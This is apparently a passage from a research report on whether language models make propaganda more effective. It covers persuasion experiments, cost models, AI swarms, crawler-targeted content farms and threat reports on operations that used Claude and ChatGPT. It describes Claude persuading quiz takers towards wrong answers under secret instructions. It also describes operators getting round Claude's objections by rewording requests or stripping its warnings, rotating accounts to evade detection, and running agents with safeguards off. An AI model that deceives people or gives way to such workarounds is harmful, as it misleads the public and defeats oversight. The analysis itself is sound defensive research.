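This is good evidence that quantity matters, but it does not isolate claims as the cause, because the limits changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims together. The tie also doesn't quite fit the theory. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making fewer than five, while the slowed-down AI made 12 and did no better. Either extra claims bring rapidly diminishing returns or the debaters had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

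Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to argue with facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made some models slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

If quantity is the main advantage, a covert operator can use only part of it. Someone posing as a lonely widower or an angry Texan cannot send 300 words in under a second without exposing the deception. Many channels, such as text messages and comment threads, also favour short replies. People in the experiment found the slowed-down AI more human. It was still about as persuasive as a coached champion and moved people roughly twice as far as ordinary online workers did. An operation that cannot hire champions would therefore be more persuasive in each conversation, and a program can also hold many conversations at the same time.

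### Persuasion and accuracy

Language models made less accurate claims in the more persuasive set-ups. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, mostly with a model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81% accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

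The errors seem to result from making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, too, people responded about equally to accurate and inaccurate claims. Their suspicion that the other party had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

This trade-off would worry an honest campaign more than a propagandist, who loses little by being wrong if the audience cannot tell. But a propagandist can also persuade without lying, so a safeguard that blocked only false statements would leave most of the persuasive power in place.

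Deception is a different test because the persuader argues for a false conclusion. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, asked people ten questions with two possible answers each. A chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had secret instructions to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

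| Chat partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the truth | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

People working alone got 70% right, so Claude helped more than the human persuaders when it was honest and did more harm when it was dishonest. The results were weaker for a second model, DeepSeek v3, which was better than people at deceiving but not significantly better overall. That comparison also reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

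Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders in how often people followed its advice began at about 13 points and fell by about a point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. When people remained highly confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. A ten-question quiz cannot show whether the same thing would happen in a friendship or romance that a fraudster uses a model to keep up for weeks.

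Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude won partly by sounding certain, since it used more words such as "completely" and "totally". The 2026 experiments do not support this as a general explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than people did and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Certainty may matter more in a trivia quiz, where the listener mainly has to decide whether the other party knows the answer. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for its human rivals, but the analysis did not clearly link its success to length.

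### Outside the laboratory

All these experiments guaranteed the persuader an audience. Participants in the 2025 study were willing to keep talking politics with an AI, staying for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two and still been paid. But they had already signed up for a paid survey. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, mentions a case in which only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. If all 73 had shifted by 14 points, about the AI's average effect on policy views in the 2026 experiments, the average across the 8,000 would have moved by about an eighth of a point. Whether an effect that small is worthwhile depends on the cost of each conversation.

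Some commentators conclude that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks AIs probably do not beat professionals outside the lab, where persuasion includes building relationships and holding attention as well as winning an argument. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) expects that turning the ability into real influence will be harder than demonstrating it. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and says that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world.

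Tadepalli argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, so their effects ought to be visible by now. This counts somewhat against predictions of mass conversion, but less against small effects or effects in private chats, which outsiders would struggle to detect even if they were common. In at least one study closer to real politics, researchers had models talk to voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in 2024 and 2025. By Tadepalli's own summary, the effects were several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, though these voters, too, had agreed to talk.

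A changed survey answer may also mean little, because people might want to please the researchers or might agree without intending to act. The fourth of the 2026 experiments therefore used real money. The researchers worked with a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each participant talked to one of 18 canvassers recruited from the firm or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more.

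This answers the objection that the AI changes only what people say. The sum was small, though, and people may have given away a bonus they had just received more easily than they would have given away their savings. The canvassers were also typing to strangers for a worthy cause, which is quite different from a fraudster asking for a bank transfer.

Models also seem able to persuade people to take political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could get people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required giving a name and email address. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether models do this better than people.

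The petition results also limit how far the quantity of information can explain persuasion. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across models and instructions, the effect on opinions did not predict the effect on signing. Opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So experiments on changing minds may be a poor guide to operations that try to rouse supporters, as the Internet Research Agency did when it got Americans to organise rallies.

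The effects also fade. A month after the 2025 conversations, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the expert experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A follow-up with a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the fundraising test, found no lasting effect of either the AI or the human persuaders on donations.

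An AI's advantage over experts is less alarming for public opinion when it shrinks from five or six points on the day of the conversation to 1.5 points the following summer. But a fraudster needs the victim to believe only until the money is gone, and a campaign can time its messages for the week of the vote. A program can also be set to talk to the same person again, though nobody yet knows whether repetition would sustain the effect or just annoy people.

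Warnings make AI somewhat less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation cut the AI's effect by about 46%, in two studies with 3,208 people. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced its effect by 28%. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not be enough to protect people. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, about three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 guessed correctly that it was an AI, and those who thought so agreed with their opponent more than those who did not. A covert operator will not give a warning, so people would have to remember one from elsewhere.

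Finally, opponents can use the same models. If two parties both have an AI arguing for them, much of the advantage might cancel out, and a poor campaign might gain more than a rich one that could already afford professionals. This is a guess, because none of these experiments had opposing AIs try to persuade the same person. It also assumes that both sides reach the same people and that developers let the best models argue either case. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could favor one side by choosing which positions its models will defend. Fraud is less likely to balance out, because a victim chatting privately with a scammer usually has nobody arguing the other side.

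## Does cheaper writing make propaganda more effective?

Cheaper writing probably does little for a campaign that only publishes, because it spends most of its money on other things and few people read what it publishes. It could help much more in a campaign that has to talk to people one at a time.

### The case that writing was never the bottleneck

In early 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model it meant to share only with researchers, and about a week later someone leaked it. Many experts expected a surge in scams and disinformation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted this in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Models only slightly weaker had been free to download for years, yet the two knew of no documented malicious use outside one research study. Careless and lazy uses had come to light, such as students cheating on homework and a university sending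 a machine-written condolence message after a shooting, so they thought it unlikely that only the malicious uses had gone unreported.

Their explanation, which they credit to Seth Lazar, is that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. Spam might be similar, since a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for it.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that a larger supply of false stories changes what people read only if such stories were scarce before or people wanted more than they could find. Neither seems to be true. Plenty of false posts already go unnoticed, and the average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small, very active group consumes most of it. These people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they seek it out. AI also doesn't give people more time to read, so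 a new false story has to compete with everything else online.

They also didn't expect better writing to help much. Propagandists could already have polished their work and often didn't bother, because an old photograph with a false caption was good enough. Since reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. This is a good answer to people who predicted the collapse of shared truth, but it sets a high bar for harm, because a campaign can damage one candidate in a close election while nearly everyone keeps reading ordinary news.

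In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that the disruption predicted for the 2024 elections had not happened, and described attention as "the main bottleneck". They added that the source of a message matters more than its quality. A poor phone video that the BBC shares will have more impact than a perfect one from a stranger, and AI can improve the stranger's video without making anyone trust the stranger. Even buying attention may not achieve much. They cited a study in which 1.7 million persuadable voters each received an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect.

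Some of the facts behind these arguments have since changed, including the lack of documented misuse. By August 2023, *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) could cite networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably by accident. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

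Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that people should rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. Such reports did appear, but they show only that propagandists use models. DiResta still treats the effect on public opinion as an open question.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also set aside, in a footnote, the idea that chatbots could pose as people, befriend strangers and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative". Experiments have since shown that models can do the persuading part very well. Narayanan and Kapoor thought from the start that personalised conversation, rather than cheaper messages, was probably the biggest threat from language models.

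Propaganda may also work without being believed, though sceptics tend to assume it can't. In an interview published by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe a Russian campaign that invented stories about luxuries Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had supposedly bought. Linvill thinks the aim was to change what people talked about, whatever they believed. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy alongside words like "yacht" or "Cartier" before, so the researchers could measure each story's share of the conversation by counting posts that contained both his name and such a word. The stories took up about 8% of the discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after each appeared.

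This weakens the claim that persuasion matters most but supports the claim about distribution. The Russians spread the stories through social media influencers, who already had audiences. Better or cheaper writing would not have provided those audiences.

### What cheaper writing saves

Musser calculated how much a language model could save a propagandist who needs large numbers of short social media posts. Without a model, each post costs the writer's hourly wage, *w*, divided by the number of posts written per hour, *L*. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The estimated cost is therefore between 6 cents and $1.91 per post, with an average of 44 cents.

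With a model, the worker reviews drafts instead of writing them. Suppose that reviewing a draft is *α* times as fast as writing a post, that generating each draft costs *IC*, and that a proportion *p* of drafts are usable. Each usable post then costs:

(*w*/*αL* + *IC*) / *p*

The model saves money whenever this comes to less than *w*/*L*. Generating text costs so little that the condition is roughly *α* > 1/*p*. If one draft in four is usable, reviewing a draft has to be more than four times as fast as writing one.

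With values from the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker who earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time costs about 36 cents a post. If reviewing is six times as fast as writing, each draft from a language model costs 6 cents to review and about 1 cent to generate. If three drafts in four are usable, a finished post costs just over 9 cents.

Musser ran 10,000 such calculations with values drawn at random from the ranges. On average, the model paid for itself when a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, it cut writing costs by about two-thirds and saved around $3 million over 10 million posts, though plausible savings ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

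These numbers are rough because the wage data come almost entirely from Russia and the range for *α* comes from studies of programmers using AI to write code. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so more of their drafts are probably usable. A campaign that wants only to distract people may not need a reviewer, and without one a post costs at most a couple of cents.

Musser's estimate also leaves out the cost of the fake accounts, which he acknowledges is often higher than the cost of the writing. A saving of $3 million would be less than a tenth of the $35 million budget proposed for the Internet Research Agency's Project Lakhta, although it is unclear how many posts that budget was meant to cover.

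The importance of cheaper writing depends on the kind of campaign, as invented budgets for two campaigns illustrate. One campaign publishes articles and posts and pays to spread them. In the other, staff hold a long private conversation with every target.

| Cost (invented figures) | Publishing campaign | Conversation campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or chatting | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| Accounts and distribution | $70,000 | $15,000 |
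| Management | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Total with human writers | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total if writing becomes free | $90,000 | $20,000 |

Free writing saves the publishing campaign a tenth of its budget, which is the most any model could save it on writing. If it spends the savings on reaching more people, it reaches about 11% more. The conversation campaign saves four-fifths of its budget, so it could talk to five times as many people for the same money, if that many are willing to talk. The sceptics can therefore be right about the publishing campaign but badly wrong about the conversation campaign.

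Models offer some advantages that a cost calculation like Musser's doesn't include. Human propagandists often save time by pasting the same text repeatedly, and investigators have caught many of them by searching for the copies. A model can word every post differently, though investigators may still find the posts by grouping messages by meaning, as Jeff Kao did with the net neutrality comments.

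Models also help propagandists write in foreign languages. Stilted sentences and idioms translated word for word have often exposed foreign operations, and models make fewer such mistakes. Musser points out that propagandists who write a language badly may have to concentrate on volume. They have more to gain from a model than agencies with fluent staff do, because those staff can already invent believable characters.

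A developer can try to take the savings away by monitoring its users and closing accounts. Musser assumed that a worker would need between half an hour and two hours to replace each closed account. If a hosted model were the only one available and three-quarters of its drafts were usable, human writers would become cheaper once the developer had about a 4% chance of catching each output. But if the propagandist can download a slightly worse model, with 70% of its drafts usable, monitoring can add no more than about $740,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, because beyond that it is cheaper to switch to the downloaded model.

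Propagandists may not be trying to save money. Musser suggests that a government department whose status depends on the size of its staff might even avoid a tool that makes staff unnecessary. Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology appeared, which suggests that ease of use may matter more than cost.

### Accounts run by AI

Much of the work of distributing propaganda is also writing, although the bottleneck argument is based on the two being separate expenses. Somebody has to run the fake accounts, join groups, answer replies and stay in character. If AI agents can do this, distribution gets cheaper too.

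Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make that claim in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Ordinary bots follow fixed scripts and mostly repeat or promote the same content.

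An operator of such a swarm might first have agents map a social network and find communities that look receptive. The agents would join under different names, pick up the local slang and post at irregular hours to evade software that looks for synchronised activity. They would try many versions of a message, copy whichever got the best response, and stay for months or years.

Schroeder and colleagues expect much of the influence to come from apparent agreement. People judge an opinion partly by how many of their peers seem to hold it, but the combined judgement of a crowd is useful only if its members think independently. If one operator runs a hundred accounts that express the same opinion in different communities, readers may treat them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, so no single message has to be very persuasive. The same accounts could harass a journalist or politician, who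 might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that the critics were fake.

They contrast this with the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter in 2016, when 1% of users saw 70% of its content and researchers could not detect any effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as an example of how cost and slow human work kept older operations from trying out many variations.

This is probably the best reply to the sceptics, because it gives a reason to doubt that distribution will stay expensive, but it answers only part of their argument. An agent can run an account, but it can't make real people follow it, and a thousand fake accounts that mostly talk to one another have no audience. Testing messages also requires readers, and an account with a dozen followers produces almost no information about which messages work.

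Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend heavily on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They recommend that platforms look for statistically unlikely coordination between accounts instead of judging whether each post is true. Platforms have mixed incentives to do so. Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, but a platform earns nothing if the fakes drive its users away. The researchers don't expect well-meaning groups to counter malicious swarms with their own, because honest campaigners can't impersonate people and outrage tends to spread further than civility.

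AI swarms are still mostly a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It expects mixed teams to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credible accounts, and models supplying volume, translation and help staying in character. Small open-weight models on ordinary hardware can already make it faster and cheaper to write short political posts in an invented person's voice, but they have not been tested in real coordinated campaigns.

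AI tools can also help foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences to target, according to Senator Mark Warner in Drozdiak (2026), *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*. That would make distribution more efficient even if people still ran all the accounts.

Simon, Altay and Mercier admitted that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies, a gap that the follow-up on swarms also deals with. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, about 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used news source in a survey of 38 African countries. Most people there would never see a swarm's posts directly. But a small audience may be enough, because the people who are online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who could pass a story on by radio or word of mouth,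 or mistake a manufactured consensus for public opinion. Models have less training data in many African languages, which could make both the propaganda and the tools for detecting it worse.

### Text written for machines

Some propagandists seem to be targeting the web crawlers that collect text for AI companies, which aren't limited by attention as human readers are. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant mainly for crawlers, to get the network's stories into the training data of future models.

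*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a marketing firm working for the Israeli government created a fake American think tank. The think tank published more than 100 reports in little over a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A large volume of cheap text might be useful for this purpose even if no person ever reads it.

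Whether it works is much less clear. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about James Talarico, a US Senate candidate, shortly before the November 2026 election. This shows that chatbots can pass propaganda on to people who trust them more than a stranger's post. But the falsehoods came from a single video, so the episode is little evidence of whether flooding the web with text has the same result.

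### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the costs of both persuasion and distribution. Persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional advertising. The version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives the chatbot range as $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. A "persuaded voter" is one additional supporter of a policy, such as in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, not someone who votes differently.

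Chen and colleagues calculate the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the chance that reaching them changes their mind. In the first experiment, chatbots and a human-made video each raised support for the tuition policy by roughly 13 percentage points at first and by about 5 points when measured around a month later. The calculation uses the later figure, so 100 conversations produce about five persuaded voters.

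They then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot. An advertisement on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. A second advertisement, which offered people $1 to take part, cost $264.35 including the payments and led to 102 conversations. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people do surveys for money.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
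|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. If it had been free, the $74 would have fallen to about $73. Almost all the money went toward getting someone to talk, as the bottleneck argument predicts. But paying a person to hold each conversation would have cost far more than 5 cents.

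The $100 for advertising is harder to defend. Political practitioners said that 1,000 views of an unskippable YouTube ad cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. Chen and colleagues assumed that such an ad would have only 1% of the effect it had in the experiment, where people had to watch and were told to pay attention. That reduces a lasting effect of 5 points to 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, which would cost $100.

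That 1% was the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 experts. The median was 14%, which would lower the price of advertising to about $7. Chen and colleagues chose the low figure because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect outside the experiment. On their numbers, if advertising keeps more than about 2% of its effect, it becomes cheaper than any of the chatbot methods.

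Some difference in treatment is reasonable, since a person who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention, but making no reduction for chatbots is too generous. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta were less engaged than those from Prolific. They also counted a conversation even if the person wrote only one message, while people in the experiments typically wrote four. Only 73 of the 102 people in the paid Meta trial wrote at least twice, and counting just those raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73. The finding that chatbots are cheaper is therefore weak, and Chen and colleagues call them only "potentially less expensive".

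The researchers were more confident that advertising is easier to expand than recruitment through Prolific. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade around 5,500. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, fewer than 1% wrote to the chatbot at least twice. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people, which would persuade 21,000 if 1% of them wrote to the chatbot at least twice.

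Per person reached, these last two results are close, with the chatbot invitation persuading about one in 2,300 and the YouTube ad about one in 2,000. Advertising has a large advantage only if ads work better than Chen and colleagues assumed. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the same month on YouTube would persuade 294,000 people.

In Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement when measured immediately afterwards. If that advantage lasted, the cost of persuading each person with a chatbot would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. But more persuasive chatbots would still not reach the 99% of people who ignore the invitation to chat.

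A covert operator might avoid buying advertisements or paying people to chat by having fake accounts reply to people who are already arguing about politics online. Pretending to be human would probably not make the chatbot less persuasive, since Chen and colleagues found no measurable difference when it did so in one version of their experiment. The main expenses would then be creating accounts, replacing those that platforms remove and getting people to answer. Neither Musser nor Chen and colleagues estimated these costs.

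## What have real propaganda campaigns gained from language models?

Language models have mostly helped propagandists produce more material. One person with a model can do much of the writing, translating and planning that used to take a small team. There is far less evidence that models have helped propagandists reach more people. The campaigns that reached large audiences usually did so through a radio station, a state broadcaster or social media accounts that already had followers.

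### How far a campaign spreads

Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It sorts operations into six categories by how far their material travels from the accounts that first posted it. In Category One, the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform, but doesn't catch on beyond them. In Category Three, it spreads in several communities on several platforms. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media carry its material, Category Five when celebrities or politicians repeat it, and Category Six when it provokes a policy change or some other concrete action, or calls for violence.

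Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report. The table below adds three ratings from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and one from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which covers two Chinese campaigns.

| Operation | Main work the model did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | One |
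| Chinese campaigns on US technology policy | Wrote comments and drew cartoons | One |
| French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote at least 8,913 articles for fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish technology company active in Malaysia | Built software to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters | Two |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist and profiled his contacts | Two |
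| One operator in Bangladesh | Wrote fake news for livestreams | Three |
| Iranian state institutions | Planned campaigns and rewrote official bulletins | Three |
| Operation linked to United Arab Emirates officials | Wrote testimony for the UN and files on critics | Three |
| Rybar, a Russian network | Wrote and translated posts and comments | Top of Three |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Wrote comments and news, and translated articles | Low Four |
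| Pro-Russian commentary in Africa | Wrote articles, many signed by an invented academic | Low Four |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and helped to manage staff | Four |

The ratings are only roughly comparable. The Argentine operation rates higher than Rybar because regional news sites printed some of its articles. But its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, while Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four partly because it broadcast on a station, but according to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded that station. The Iranian opposition network also had its own television and radio, but Anthropic put it in Category Two because it relied on its own outlets.

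The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the material, and it doesn't suit operations aimed at a handful of people. The operation linked to the Emirates prepared testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where reaching a few dozen diplomats might matter more than getting a million views. Anthropic's report is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. Its summary describes testimony delivered in a live session, but its account of the case describes delivery as a goal and doesn't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

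### One operator, many jobs

The French agency LKM Company set up about 70 fake local news sites in mid-2025 and used Anthropic's model Claude to fill them with articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some articles from scratch. It also rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. Anthropic believes the agency took whichever side its clients paid for.

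Anthropic does not estimate how many people the model replaced. If a writer could rewrite ten articles a day, which is only a guess, the 8,913 articles would take one person about three and a half years. The network ran for somewhere between six months and a little over a year before Anthropic closed the account, so Claude did the work of perhaps three to seven full-time writers. That is a useful saving for an advertising agency, but small compared with the hundreds of people the Internet Research Agency employed. Claude's ability to write in 20 languages may have mattered more, since very few agencies could find staff to do that.

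The operator in Bangladesh automated more of the work with a program that, on each run, asked Claude for 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. All of them favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. Other software turned the text into audio and video and queued it on YouTube. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which would take about a hundred runs. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection, and boasted that "no one knows the news is fake". Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic found no sign that they reached people beyond those channels.

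Four other accounts belonged to people producing material for Russian state media. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news into articles in Russian. A contractor wrote in Spanish for Latin American readers, and an employee of a state-owned outlet produced captions, headlines and voice-over scripts, some of which went on air. In one case Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present the claims as confirmed. Anthropic thinks such output would normally take a team of trained editors, but could not determine how much of the outlets' material came from Claude.

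In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to manage employees and write for them. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator scored employees' articles against criteria Claude had written, then asked it whom to keep and whom to fire. When Claude objected that the scoring was political, the operator described the criteria in neutral terms and continued. The operation still needed its employees but could run with fewer managers.

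Chinese police, too, seem to have added AI to a large workforce instead of using it to replace people. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help polishing reports on "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI, the reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere, along with AI for monitoring, translation and writing. The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, but OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims.

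Propagandists have also recently begun to let AI do more of the work of running accounts. Citing US officials and security researchers, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) report in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel have each used hundreds of AI agents to open fake accounts and post from them with very little human help. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, mostly with the safeguards turned off. These campaigns are early versions of the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues predicted, but the officials called them crude, and no figure has been published for how many real people they reached.

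### A fake newspaper before and after

Threat reports rarely include a baseline from before a campaign used a language model. Researchers had one for DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, because its operators changed their methods while it was running. At first they copied articles word for word from other sites, mainly the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own. On September 20, 2023, they began using a language model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. One article published that day contained a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

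Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared articles from before and after the switch. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day afterwards as it had in its busier period beforehand. The researchers left out the two months just before the switch, when output had fallen sharply, because including them would have exaggerated the model's effect. They could not rule out that the operators had also changed something else, such as the number of staff.

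A fake news site doesn't need a language model to publish in volume. The site published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, or about 94 a day, and it must have published dozens a day even when its operators only copied. Its total for the period is more than twice what Anthropic found across the French agency's entire network.

The model gave the operators more source articles to choose from. Previously they had to find English articles that already suited them, but now they could slant an article from a mainstream outlet or translate one from Russian. The model left notes in some articles that describe instructions to be cynical about NATO and to favour Republicans over Democrats. The operators also had a model score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to publish.

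Wack and colleagues' measure does not support their claim that the range of topics nearly doubled. They estimated how each article's content was divided among 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that division, which is low when one topic dominates and high when the article is spread evenly over many. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%. It also measures how mixed each article is rather than how varied the site is. A site that covered all 28 topics would score close to zero if each article stuck to one. The change in sources and the increase in coverage of guns and crime are better evidence that the site became broader. The increase in guns and crime coverage remained after the researchers adjusted for articles about the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

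To compare persuasiveness, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible. The older articles were copied almost word for word from partisan outlets, which had published them for real readers. The model's rewrites were therefore about as persuasive as writing the operators had already been getting for free.

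Wack and colleagues think the main purpose of the model's articles was to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that its occasional invented stories would seem respectable. One of those stories, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users and to members of the US Congress. Even if a person wrote it, the model's articles may have made it more believable by surrounding it with ordinary news. The survey did not test this, because its questions were about individual articles.

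The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and similar sites appeared within months. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,646 articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on a later set of 84 websites, which impersonated news outlets and were aimed at France. French officials and the security firm Recorded Future had linked the sites to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that also spread the false stories about President Zelenskyy's luxuries.

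The operators evidently did not read much of what they published. Icard and colleagues used another model to look for traces of the instructions and found them on 50 of the 84 sites, in 238 articles, about 9% of the total. Some articles opened with a claim of 30 years' expertise, and others switched to English. One ended with the model's account of how it had followed ten instructions, including condemning President Emmanuel Macron and Ukraine's leaders, praising Vladimir Putin and removing any mention of other media. Another article blamed Macron's government for neglecting the theft of expensive bicycles.

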